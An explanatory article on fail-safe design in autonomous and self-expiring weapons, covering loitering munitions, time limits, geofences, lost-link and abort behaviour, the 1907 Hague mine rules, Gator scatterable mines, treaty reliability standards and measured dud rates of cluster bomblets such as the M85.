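# Fail-safe design of autonomous weapons: time limits, geofences, lost-link behaviour, abort and recall

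## What it means for a weapon to fail safely

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The people who use it decide when to launch it, where to send it and what kind of object it may attack. After that they may have no part in what it does, so any means of stopping it must be built in before launch or reach it in time. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault or a lost input leads to the least harmful available state, as when a railway signal turns red because it has lost power. Navies were arguing about fail-safe devices for sea mines before the First World War. Fail-safe design is harder for a weapon that searches for its own targets for hours over a wide area, because a great deal can change between launch and attack.

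Suppose an air force launches a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits or searches over an area before diving on a target, to look for air-defence radars behind enemy lines. Three hours later the two governments announce a ceasefire, but the drone is still circling. A radar crew below may switch on its set, perhaps only to check that the other side is keeping the truce.

The ceasefire is invented, but weapons of this type exist. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes one, the Harpy, and advertises it in the brochure *HARPY* (2025) as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how it works. Operators program a route and a loitering area, and the drone flies there and searches for radar signals in frequency bands they chose before launch. When it finds a match, it can home in and strike without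 supervision. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone can break off its dive and return to circling, which ends that attack but not the search. IAI advertises nine hours of endurance, so up to six hours would remain in the ceasefire case.

Bode and Watts point out that it is unclear whether any military has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode, and IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s. Whether the Harpy counts as autonomous is also open to some dispute. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls it "arguably" autonomous by the American definition. That definition, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), depends on who picks the target. An operator picks a target by naming a particular formation of tanks, but not by naming only a model of tank. Telling the Harpy to attack "any radar in these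 frequency bands" looks much more like naming a model. The definition also includes weapons that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon may well have a stop button.

### Ways of stopping it

The drone might stop by itself because its time has run out. If the operators had limited the search to two hours, it would have ended before the ceasefire began. A time limit alone doesn't determine what then happens to the munition. *Amended Protocol II*, a treaty on mines and booby-traps, defines three outcomes for mines, and the same terms are used here. Self-destruct means a built-in mechanism destroys the munition after a set time or event. Self-neutralization means a built-in mechanism makes it inoperable without destroying it. Self-deactivation means it stops working because an essential component, usually a battery, irreversibly runs out. Only self-destruct gets rid of the explosive,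 but self-deactivation has the advantage of not relying on an extra device, since batteries run down anyway.

A dud is a munition that has not functioned as intended and may still explode. Duds are a particular problem with submunitions, the many small explosive munitions that a single shell, rocket or bomb releases, because even a low failure rate leaves several duds on the ground after each attack.

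A weapon can also be limited by place. A geofence is a boundary stored in the system, which can be set to keep the weapon inside it, keep the weapon outside it, or allow attacks only within it. A geofence would keep the drone away from a city or a neutral border, but it would not stop attacks after the ceasefire, because the radars the drone may attack would still be inside the fence.

A lost link occurs when the radio or satellite connection between operator and vehicle is down for longer than a set time. Designers have to decide in advance whether the vehicle will then circle, return home, land, or carry on with the mission. The choice matters in the ceasefire case if the operators cannot reach the drone.

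If the link works, the operators can send an order. An abort cancels an attack already under way, a recall brings back a vehicle or weapon already sent, and a command destruct signal destroys or disables a missile or vehicle in flight. Makers of loitering munitions advertise the abort most. The operator of IAI's Harop, a later relative of the Harpy with a camera, picks the target on a video feed and can abort the attack during the drone's dive, then attack again with the same drone. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists "abort and re-attack" among the selling points of a smaller model, and the company told Janes, the defence publisher, that its operators can stop an attack at any stage. In a ceasefire an abort is not enough, because the drone is still in the air afterwards with a live warhead and somebody has to decide where it goes.

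Any order sent to a weapon from outside depends on a signal, which an enemy can jam or spoof. Jamming covers the signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Both also work against satellite navigation, so they can disrupt a geofence.

### No state is safe for everyone

A railway signal can fail safely by stopping trains, because a stopped train is usually safe. A weapon in the air has no equivalent safe state, and everything it could do instead of attacking puts somebody at risk.

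If a loitering munition cuts its engine in flight, it falls and endangers anyone below, even if its warhead stays inert. The Mini Harpy, for example, weighs 50 kilograms, including a 7-kilogram warhead. If it comes down in one piece, civilians may find and handle it, or the enemy may take it apart to learn how it works. If it blows itself up in the air, it scatters fragments over the area below, and in the first hour of a truce, soldiers could easily mistake an explosion over the front line for an attack. If it flies on without attacking, it will run out of fuel or battery power at an unplanned location.

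Returning to base may be the best option for a large drone with wheels and a runway. But it means flying an armed munition back over friendly troops, whose own air defences may shoot at it, and people then have to approach it on the ground. *Loitering Munitions*, a report from NATO's munitions-safety centre, MSIAC, treats retrieval and reuse as new for munitions and finds that no existing safety programme fits them well. Airworthiness certification, the usual route for aircraft, would be a natural candidate, but MSIAC knows of no loitering munition developed to that standard.

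Which response counts as the "least harmful available" in the definition of fail-safe depends on the drone's situation. The airframe and remaining fuel determine which responses are available, and the drone's location determines how harmful each would be. Ditching is hard to beat over open sea but may be the worst option over a town. Designers can write rules for this, such as "return if there is fuel, otherwise fly to a chosen crash site", but they write them before launch, and the drone has to apply them using whatever position data it still has.

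### Always and never

Even with a perfect safe state, designers would still have to decide when the weapon should enter it. A safeguard can err by letting the weapon act when it should not, or by stopping the weapon when it should have acted. Making one error rarer tends to make the other more common.

In testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) describes the always/never dilemma. For deterrence to work, the United States must always be able to present a credible nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack. It must also have high assurance that nobody will ever use a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, letting lower commanders launch makes a surprise attack on the leadership less useful to an enemy, but it also makes it more likely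 that someone confused or disobedient will fire. Feaver also distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that will "fail impotent", which seems to mean a system that harms nobody by accident but cannot be used when the order is genuine.

He does not think that every gain on the "never" side requires an equal loss on the other. American warheads contain sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, acceleration and change of altitude of a real delivery. The sensors keep an accidentally dropped bomb inert but barely interfere with a real attack, because the flight itself supplies the right conditions. He still sees no single optimal solution, and he warns of a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions give subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds that their commanders may not know about. A drone crew would have the same incentive to work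 around a safeguard that keeps stopping valid attacks.

The analogy is limited because a nuclear weapon in its silo does nothing without an order, whereas the drone over the radar site already has its order and will attack unless something stops it.

Suppose a drone has lost contact with its commanders, and let *p* be the probability that they still want the attack. Let *A* be the harm of attacking when they do not, and *M* the harm of holding back when they do. Carrying on has the lower expected harm only if (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pM*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *M*). This threshold is 90 per cent if an unwanted attack is nine times as bad as a missed one, and 50 per cent if the two are equally bad. Nobody can measure *A* and *M* precisely, and they differ between a warship at sea and a radar beside a hospital. But *p* generally falls as the time since last contact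 grows, which is a large part of the case for timers.

Designers can build either answer into the weapon. Under stop-on-command, the weapon continues its attack unless it receives an order to stop, which leans towards "always". Under renewed permission, which leans towards "never", the weapon stops unless its permission to continue is refreshed at intervals, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. An enemy with a jammer can exploit either design, by blocking the order to stop so that the attack continues or by blocking the renewal so that it ends.

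### The rule of 1907

States tried to write fail-safe behaviour into law long before weapons had computers. On 18 October 1907, delegates at The Hague signed the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, or Hague Convention VIII. A contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, and the delegates wanted to protect peaceful shipping without giving up the mines.

Article I, in the text that the State Department publishes, prohibits laying unanchored mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control. It also prohibits laying anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and using torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark. A modern engineer would recognise these safeguards. The unanchored mine has a timer that starts when control is lost, the anchored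 mine has a boundary of sorts, and the torpedo becomes harmless after a specific event, missing its target.

The convention does not define "harmless" and has no test for whether a mine becomes so. Powers that did not yet own suitable mines promised only to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Under Article VII the rules bind only the parties, and only if every belligerent in the war is a party. The convention came into force on 26 January 1910 for a term of seven years, which ended during the First World War, but it continues after that for any state that has not withdrawn.

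A later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without being touched. The study concludes that the convention has nevertheless shaped the customary law on sea mines, but this influence is not evidence that the mines themselves became harmless on time.

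### What can go wrong

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to mines, but it lists ways in which an autonomous weapon can fail. These include human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors. The directive also lists enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, as well as unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, had almost the same list. The next version may differ, because President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

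Roughly half of these causes are deliberate enemy actions, which sets weapons apart from most machines that engineers make fail-safe. An enemy who learns which input sends a drone into its safe state will try to supply that input, and one who learns which input keeps it attacking may use that too.

The directive also takes a side in the always/never dilemma. The department defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

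The drone in the ceasefire case is hard to classify here. Its software and sensors work, nobody is jamming it, and it is doing what its operators told it to do that morning, but their intention has since changed. The truce could count as an unanticipated situation, but a drone that monitors itself for faults would find none and would carry on to the next radar. It will stop only if a limit set before launch has run out, a permission lapses because nobody renews it, or an order to stop gets through.

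## How mines and bomblets are made to expire

Land mines posed the ceasefire problem long before drones did. A vehicle or a footstep can still set off a mine after the people who laid it have stopped fighting, and a simple mine can stay live for decades. American engineers responded with scatterable mines, which are spread by aircraft, artillery or vehicles and stop working by themselves. Part of the motive was to keep their own troops mobile. The Naval Weapons Center's *DOD Tri-Service Air-Delivered Land Mine Program* (1989), a US Navy description of a system called Gator, describes the permanence of older minefields as a tactical disadvantage because it restricted friendly forces later.

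### From release to self-destruction

Gator is a cluster bomb filled with mines. The Air Force version holds 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines, each about five inches across. Before or after loading the bomb onto the aircraft, ground crew turn a switch on it to one of three self-destruct times. On most American mines of this kind the choices are 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors on mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Everything after release is automatic:

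1. As the bomb leaves the aircraft, a lanyard starts its fuze and a wire fires a battery in the bomb, which reaches full power in about a second and charges a set of capacitors.
2. At a preset time or height, the fuze sets off a cutting charge that splits the casing. The shock closes a switch, and the capacitors send a pulse of current towards every mine.
3. The pulse crosses into each mine magnetically. It breaks a glass ampoule of electrolyte inside the mine's own lithium battery, removes the first of three safety locks and sets the self-destruct time.
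4. The mines scatter. This frees a pin in the side of each one, which the dispenser had held in place, and removes the second lock.
5. A clock inside the mine runs for two minutes while the mine falls and comes to rest. The third lock comes off after impact, and the mine arms.
6. The sensors start work. The anti-personnel mine throws out 40-foot tripwires, and the anti-tank mine begins watching for changes in the magnetic field. Both also explode if somebody disturbs them.
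7. If nothing has set the mine off by the time its crew chose, it blows itself up.

The mine has no power until the glass breaks, so one that never receives the pulse cannot sense anything or arm itself. Once running, the mine also explodes if its clock develops an error or its battery voltage falls too low. If it fails to explode, the battery keeps draining until the sensors and firing circuit stop working, which GAO says happens within 120 days.

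Exploding when the clock malfunctions is fail-safe only if a live mine is worse than an unscheduled explosion. That is probably true on average, but the explosion could still kill or injure someone standing beside the mine. Even a mine that works perfectly explodes at a time local people cannot know. The Navy describes no way to change that time once the pulse has set it, so if a truce begins two days into a 15-day setting, the field stays live for another 13 days.

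### Timers, burning powder and flat batteries

An electronic timer like Gator's can run for hours or weeks, and a crew can set it shortly before use. But self-destruction depends on the battery starting, the clock running, the firing circuit surviving a fall from an aircraft, and the detonator still lining up with the main charge. The circuit can be designed to trigger the explosion if the clock makes an error, which covers some faults, but it can't do this if it is completely dead.

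Many bomblets use a pyrotechnic delay instead, which is a short column of slow-burning powder leading to a detonator. A bomblet is supposed to explode on impact, so its self-destruct device only has to act soon afterwards, which burning powder can do without electricity. The maker fixes the length of the delay at the factory. The device works only if the powder column is dry, unbroken and lit. In some designs the movement that arms the fuze also lights the delay, so a fuze that jams halfway through arming can prevent both the explosion on impact and the backup self-destruction.

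Letting a battery run down is the least demanding of the three methods, because nothing has to happen at a particular moment. It is also the least precise, since temperature and current drain both affect battery life. It works only if the mine cannot fire without its battery. A pressure mine with a spring and striker has no battery, which is why the older American mines that soldiers lay by hand can stay dangerous for years.

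Whether a sea mine expires also depends on how it gets its power. The classic contact mine has soft metal horns, each with a glass vial of electrolyte inside. When a ship bends a horn, the vial breaks and the horn becomes a battery, which fires the mine. Gator's ampoule works in the same way but has the opposite effect on safety, because the contact mine generates current only when it is struck and has no charge to lose before then. Modern influence mines need constant power for their sensors, so they stop working when their batteries run out.

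Many modern sea mines carry a sterilizer, a device that permanently disables the mine after a preset period, for example by draining its battery. Some can also be set to self-destruct. Anchored mines can also have a switch that stays in the armed position only while the mooring cable pulls on it. If the cable breaks, the mine disarms, as the Hague rule of 1907 required. A sterilized mine may still contain hundreds of kilograms of explosive, and minehunting crews have to treat it as live because they cannot tell from outside whether the sterilizer worked.

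### One in ten, one in a thousand

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines self-destruction and related terms, and also sets numerical requirements for expiry. It does not cover anti-ship mines. Under its technical annex, states must design and build remotely delivered anti-personnel mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still "function as a mine" 120 days after emplacement.

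The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside a marked, guarded and fenced area. Mines that fire fragments in a narrow arc are also exempt for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them. The figures don't apply to anti-vehicle mines, so they cover only 22 of the 94 mines in an Air Force Gator. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines must have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralization device and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible". Governments tried to go further in the talks before the convention's 2006 review conference, but they reached no consensus on limiting the active life of mines other than anti-personnel mines, according to a coordinator's report held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

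The standard's wording covers only "activated" mines, so it excludes a mine that never received its pulse, although its explosive is still there. A mine with a flat battery no longer functions as a mine, but it still has to be cleared. A field of 1,000 activated mines could meet the standard with 100 still intact after a month, if 99 of those had stopped working by day 120.

The one-in-1,000 figure looks strict, but two fairly modest mechanisms can reach it together. A mine is still live after 120 days only if self-destruction has failed and the back-up has failed too. Write *S* for the first failure and *B* for the second. Then

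P(*S* and *B*) = P(*S*) × P(*B* given *S*).

If self-destruction fails in one mine out of ten, and the battery outlasts its limit in one out of 100 of those, both safeguards fail in one mine out of 1,000.

Testing batteries on ordinary mines gives P(*B*), the failure rate among all mines, which equals P(*B* given *S*) only if the two failures are independent. Suppose tests show that self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of mines and the back-up in 1 per cent, but half of the back-up failures come from a defect that also stops self-destruction. That defect alone leaves 0.5 per cent of all mines live. Including the few in which both mechanisms fail by coincidence, about 5.5 mines per 1,000 stay live, more than five times the limit, although the same test results would meet the limit if the failures were independent.

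A stalled clock circuit is one such defect. The mine never reaches its self-destruct time, and it may also draw less current, so the battery lasts longer. A bad production batch or years in a hot depot could weaken several parts at once. Other shared faults do not count against the standard because they leave a dud rather than a working mine. A broken detonator, for example, prevents the mine from self-destructing or going off under a vehicle.

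GAO reported Pentagon reliability figures far better than the treaty requires, at 99.99 per cent for self-destruction and more than 99.999 per cent for self-deactivation. If the two mechanisms failed independently, fewer than one mine in a billion would remain live. Testing could not confirm that rate, since demonstrating the self-destruct figure alone with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 mines in a row without a failure. A defect that disabled both mechanisms in one mine per million would make the combined figure wrong by a factor of 1,000. GAO also cited a contractor's report of very large numbers of dud American mines and bomblets on the battlefield in Kuwait.

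### Why self-destruction did not exempt cluster munitions

Under Amended Protocol II, a mine that expires reliably enough is lawful. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines whether they expire or not. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions requires expiry features for an exemption but does not treat them as sufficient. Its Article 2 exempts a weapon only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

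Under Article 2, these conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. Self-destruction helps only with the second, since it does not protect people in the area when several hundred bomblets land. The drafters therefore added the single-target condition. The limit on numbers serves both purposes. The minimum weight leaves room for a proper sensor and fuze, and makes each submunition harder for a child to pick up and carry off.

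German SMArt 155 artillery shells meet the conditions. Each releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute while scanning for an armoured vehicle and fire at one if they find it. In effect, the convention exempts a small weapon that picks its own target, as long as it searches for one object and expires if it finds none. The American CBU-105 bomb also has target sensors and self-destruct devices, but the exception doesn't cover it because it releases 40 warheads.

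Some governments had hoped for an exemption based on self-destruction or a low dud rate alone. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet with a self-destruct device. *M85* (2007) undermined their case during the negotiations by comparing the bomblet's test results with its results in combat. The study was by Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and bomblets. In a foreword to the September 2025 re-release, the charity argues that bomblets are inherently a compromise, because a small fuze has to trade reliability against effectiveness. It adds that complicated self-destruct devices can make duds less predictable and clearance more dangerous.

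Its main argument is that even a low failure rate leaves many duds when enough bomblets are used. If the cluster munitions used over southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed at a rate of 1 per cent, they would still have left about 40,000 duds. The foreword also compares two versions of the same American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. At a 10 per cent failure rate for both, 500 missiles would leave 50 duds in the first case and 47,500 in the second. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for the ban, but that does not affect the arithmetic, which answers the common reply that every weapon leaves some duds. The argument is much weaker against a shell with two bomblets, which is roughly the limit set by Article 2.

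### Where states stand in 2025 and 2026

The United States has joined neither ban, but it has accepted *Amended Protocol II*. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, withdrew the Biden administration's policy, which had limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea. The interim policy in the memo from the Department of War (2025) has no express geographic limits and lets regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances.

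The memo keeps the ban on "persistent" mines, those without self-destruct and self-deactivation. It also goes beyond the protocol by requiring all activated mines, including anti-tank mines and those laid by hand, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with self-deactivation as a back-up. It sets no failure rate for the anti-tank mines but requires reliability checks on both mechanisms in the stockpile. The services may also buy systems that a commander can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes. These would avoid the problem of Gator's fixed time but would depend on a working link.

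Hegseth asked for a recommended final policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. In April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) still asked what the current policy was, and whether American forces had dropped Gator mines near Iranian villages in March, as photographs and press reports suggested. The Open Source Munitions Portal, an archive of identified weapon images, includes a Gator anti-tank mine from the war, with remains of the fitting that shows it came from an air-dropped bomb. The protocol's numerical standard does not cover anti-tank mines. Human Rights Watch also asked whether anti-personnel mines had been dropped with it, since the standard Gator load contains both types.

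Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, and Poland has talked of stockpiling up to a million, according to an updated brief from the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2021). Ukraine claims to have "suspended" its obligations during the war. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty has no provision for suspension. The treaty also does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict.

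Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Vanuatu has since joined, and DanChurchAid, a Danish aid agency, counted 112 parties in September 2026. In its notice of withdrawal, Lithuania justified leaving partly by claiming "significant advancements" since 2008, including better self-destruct mechanisms that would "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid rejects this, and finds no cluster munition on the market or in development that changes the main conclusions of its M85 study.

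The United States is buying new cluster shells on similar grounds. In September 2025 it gave Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli government, a four-year contract for the XM1208, a 155-millimetre artillery shell. The database HigherGov lists the award as sole-source, with a ceiling of $829.1 million. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, and Mines Action Canada describes the contract as a resumption of production. According to Army documents reported by The Intercept (2026), the shell is designed to have a dud rate below 1 per cent, which it is supposed to achieve with more complex fuzes and self-destruct features. Article 2 has no dud-rate threshold, so this rate would not exempt the shell even if the two countries were parties. The rate is also only a design target, and researchers told The Intercept that low failure rates in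 testing do not carry over to real use.

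## How often self-destruct and self-deactivation have failed

The Pentagon claimed that one in 10,000 of its scatterable mines would fail to self-destruct. The 1991 Gulf War was the first large combat test of these mines, and afterwards a clearance company counted those still lying in part of Kuwait. It found far more than the claimed rate predicts, but the count is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears.

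### Twelve expected, 1,977 found

The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps told GAO that they had used 117,634 scatterable mines in the war, all designed to self-destruct. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft dropped on suspected Scud missile transporters and other targets. Marine artillery fired the rest to strengthen a defensive position. The Army found no confirmed use by its own forces but was unsure whether its records were complete.

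The Pentagon based its failure rate on proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines behind. If the same rate held in the war, the expected number of mines that failed to self-destruct was

117,634 × 0.0001 ≈ 12.

Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of them, an area of about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. CMS reported finding 1,977 dud American scatterable mines there. They included two types fired by artillery, the anti-tank RAAM and the anti-personnel ADAM. (The number of ADAMs used is what remains after subtracting the other two types from the total.)

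| Mine | Reported used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, both types | 116,770 | 1,046 |
| RAAM | 432 | 746 |
| ADAM | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

Several facts support the count. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, so the company gained nothing by inflating the number of items. About 150 of its staff were retired American military bomb-disposal specialists. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines visited during the work, judged the company's methods and records thorough and accurate, and saw unexploded American munitions. But GAO did not examine the evidence behind the company's figures.

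### The Pentagon's objections

In a letter to GAO in September 2002, the Department of Defense called the CMS data "questionable" and said the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. Its best example was the RAAM, of which CMS reported 746 duds although American forces had fired only 432. CMS had also recorded them as M75s, a model the department says nobody used in the war. The ADAM figures look doubtful too, because they imply a dud rate of at least 43 per cent.

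American forces may also have used more mines than they recorded. Many records of the war were lost or destroyed, and according to an Army report quoted by GAO, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. Poor records could explain the RAAM mismatch, but they cannot reconcile the claimed failure rate with the 1,977 duds. At one failure in 10,000, that many duds would require nearly 20 million mines, and the entire American stockpile in 1990 was about 19 million.

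Leaving out both artillery mines removes the most suspect figures. The 1,046 dud Gators counted in just one sector are still 0.9 per cent of all the Gators reported used, or 90 times the claimed rate. The Pentagon offered no count of its own, and one of its studies had used the CMS data to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield.

CMS found 205 anti-tank and 841 anti-personnel Gator mines, although an Air Force Gator bomb holds more than three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel mine. If all the bombs had that mix, anti-personnel mines became duds about 13 times as often as anti-tank mines. They may be less reliable, but a difference this large also fits the Pentagon's suspicion that CMS misidentified some of what it found.

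### What the count can and cannot prove

CMS counted unexploded mines, and a mine can fail to explode even if its timer works. In Gator tests described by GAO, 99 per cent of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of those, 3 per cent of the anti-tank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines did not arm. At those rates, the war would have left about 4,000 unarmed Gators on the ground even if every timer had worked, assuming unarmed mines do not destroy themselves. The CMS count and the Pentagon's claim about mines that armed properly could therefore both be right.

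Former CMS staff told GAO that the mines had not self-destructed as designed and could have exploded if disturbed. They also described what they thought were Gators exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. But the published totals do not separate mines that had armed from mines that had not. They are even less useful for judging self-deactivation, because a mine remains on the ground and can still be counted after its battery has run down.

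The Army's own documents are stronger evidence against the claimed rate. According to its 1998 field manual, 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which would be roughly 2,400 to 5,900 of the mines used in the Gulf War. An Army study in 2000 found dud rates above 7 per cent for RAAMs with short-duration fuzes and above 10 per cent for those with long-duration fuzes.

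In a test of another system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Of these, 24 had not armed, six exploded early and one exploded late, but only one was a dud that could still explode. If the claimed rate were correct, about one in 18 tests of this size would produce at least one such dud, so this result alone is weak evidence against it. But all American self-destructing mines since 1970 have used the same basic self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so a weakness found in one type may exist in the others.

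American bomb-disposal teams do not rely on the timers. Their procedure for Gators is to wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a 50 per cent margin, and then normally to blow up any remaining mines from a distance. The timers were also supposed to let friendly forces move through old minefields, which requires commanders to trust them. But Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran who later became a Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations.

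### Gators in Iran

The last known combat use of Gators before 2026 was in the 1991 war, apart from unconfirmed reports of their use in Afghanistan in 2001, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*. On 26 March 2026, photographs appeared on social media of mines scattered across a residential area outside the Iranian city of Shiraz. Four munitions experts who examined the photographs for the Washington Post identified the mines as Gator anti-tank mines, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The United States is the only party to the Iran war known to have them.

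CBS News could not independently verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. On 4 April the command released photographs of F-16s flying with four cluster bombs each. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) linked them to the mines.

This is good evidence that American forces used Gators, but not that the timers failed. A working Gator can lie intact for up to 15 days, so a mine dropped on the day the photographs appeared might not have been due to explode until 10 April. To show a failure, investigators would need the date of the drop and a dated sighting of an intact mine more than 15 days later. Even if every timer works, the mines endanger civilians before they self-destruct. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that vehicles other than the heavy ones they are designed to hit could set them off.

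### A backup that shares its parts

Mines were a minority of the duds CMS found in Kuwait, and about 118,000 were bomblets. After the war, the US Army considered fitting its bomblets with self-destruct fuzes. Israel Military Industries (IMI) had developed the M85 bomblet to deal with the same problem, and British and Israeli forces used it in combat. Norwegian People's Aid published a study of the M85 in 2007, written by a team that included a former British Army bomb-disposal officer and a Norwegian defence scientist. The study explains how the fuze works.

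The type of artillery shell used in Lebanon carries 49 M85s and pushes them out several hundred metres above the ground. Each bomblet keeps spinning, which throws a locking pin outwards, while a ribbon catches the air and unscrews a striker. This frees a slide, which moves sideways and brings a detonator under the striker, arming the bomblet. The slide's movement also lights a pyrotechnic delay, which serves as the backup. On landing, the striker should hit the detonator. If the bomblet does not explode, the delay should set off the same detonator 15 seconds after the delay was lit, usually five to seven seconds after impact.

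A jammed slide or a faulty detonator therefore disables both mechanisms. The study identifies at least 20 things that can go wrong before the bomblet has armed.

Norway's army tested the M85 in 2006 by firing 192 shells, containing 9,408 bomblets, at a field of hard gravel. It found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11 per cent. Of these, 95 had never armed, so the self-destruct backup could not set them off. Another 35 bomblets armed, but their impact mechanism failed. The backup set off 26 of them and failed in the other nine.

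The backup worked in about three cases out of four but reduced the number of duds by only a fifth, from 130 to 104. The success rate is a rough estimate because, with only 35 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 86 per cent.

Unarmed duds could also explode. Norwegian researchers put 93 of them in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes each to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded, though the researchers had expected none to. The tests showed that knocks and vibration could restart the arming sequence, although IMI had described the locking pin as a safety mechanism that stops people from arming a dud by hand.

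### Eight shells in southern Lebanon

Israel fired shells containing M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. It did not disclose how many shells it fired or where they landed, so researchers for Norwegian People's Aid estimated the failure rate from the debris. They studied six sites in detail, and at four of these a clearance team searched for duds on the surface and to a depth of 20 centimetres. The researchers also looked for empty shell casings and base parts to work out how many shells had opened. Each shell held 49 bomblets, so they multiplied the number of shells by 49 to get the number of bomblets.

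They reached a firm figure for three of the six sites, all of them fully searched:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The estimate of about 10 per cent in combat thus comes from 42 duds and no more than eight shells. The sample is small but large enough to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate at these sites, because at that rate only about four duds would have been expected.

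The sites may not represent all M85 strikes in Lebanon, because the researchers could study only places where somebody had reported duds. At a 1 per cent failure rate, about six shells in ten would leave no duds, and nobody would report those strikes. The true average could therefore be lower than 10 per cent. At another site, a clearance charity estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief visit, but it expected a full search to find more duds.

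Other choices lowered the estimate. The study excluded shells that had opened too low or not at all, in order to measure the performance of the bomblet rather than the shell. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells had left another 43 duds. Including them would raise the failure rate there to 25 per cent, which is closer to what a farmer returning to the land would face.

### Why combat was worse than the test

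The ground in southern Lebanon was mainly hard and lightly vegetated, so mud and dense undergrowth can't explain most of the gap. The Israeli crews were also professional soldiers firing from home territory under comparatively little stress. According to the study, results would probably be worse with old, badly stored stock fired into soft ground.

The size of the propellant charge probably mattered. In Norway the failure rate rose from 0.92 per cent with a medium charge to 1.47 per cent with a larger one. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, and bomblets leaving a fast-spinning shell are more likely to crush each other's fuzes. Israel also has longer guns that can use a larger charge than any in the test, although the researchers could not establish which charges its crews used. Some duds had damage from collisions or from another bomblet exploding nearby. The researchers doubted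 that age made much difference, although the Israeli bomblets dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones.

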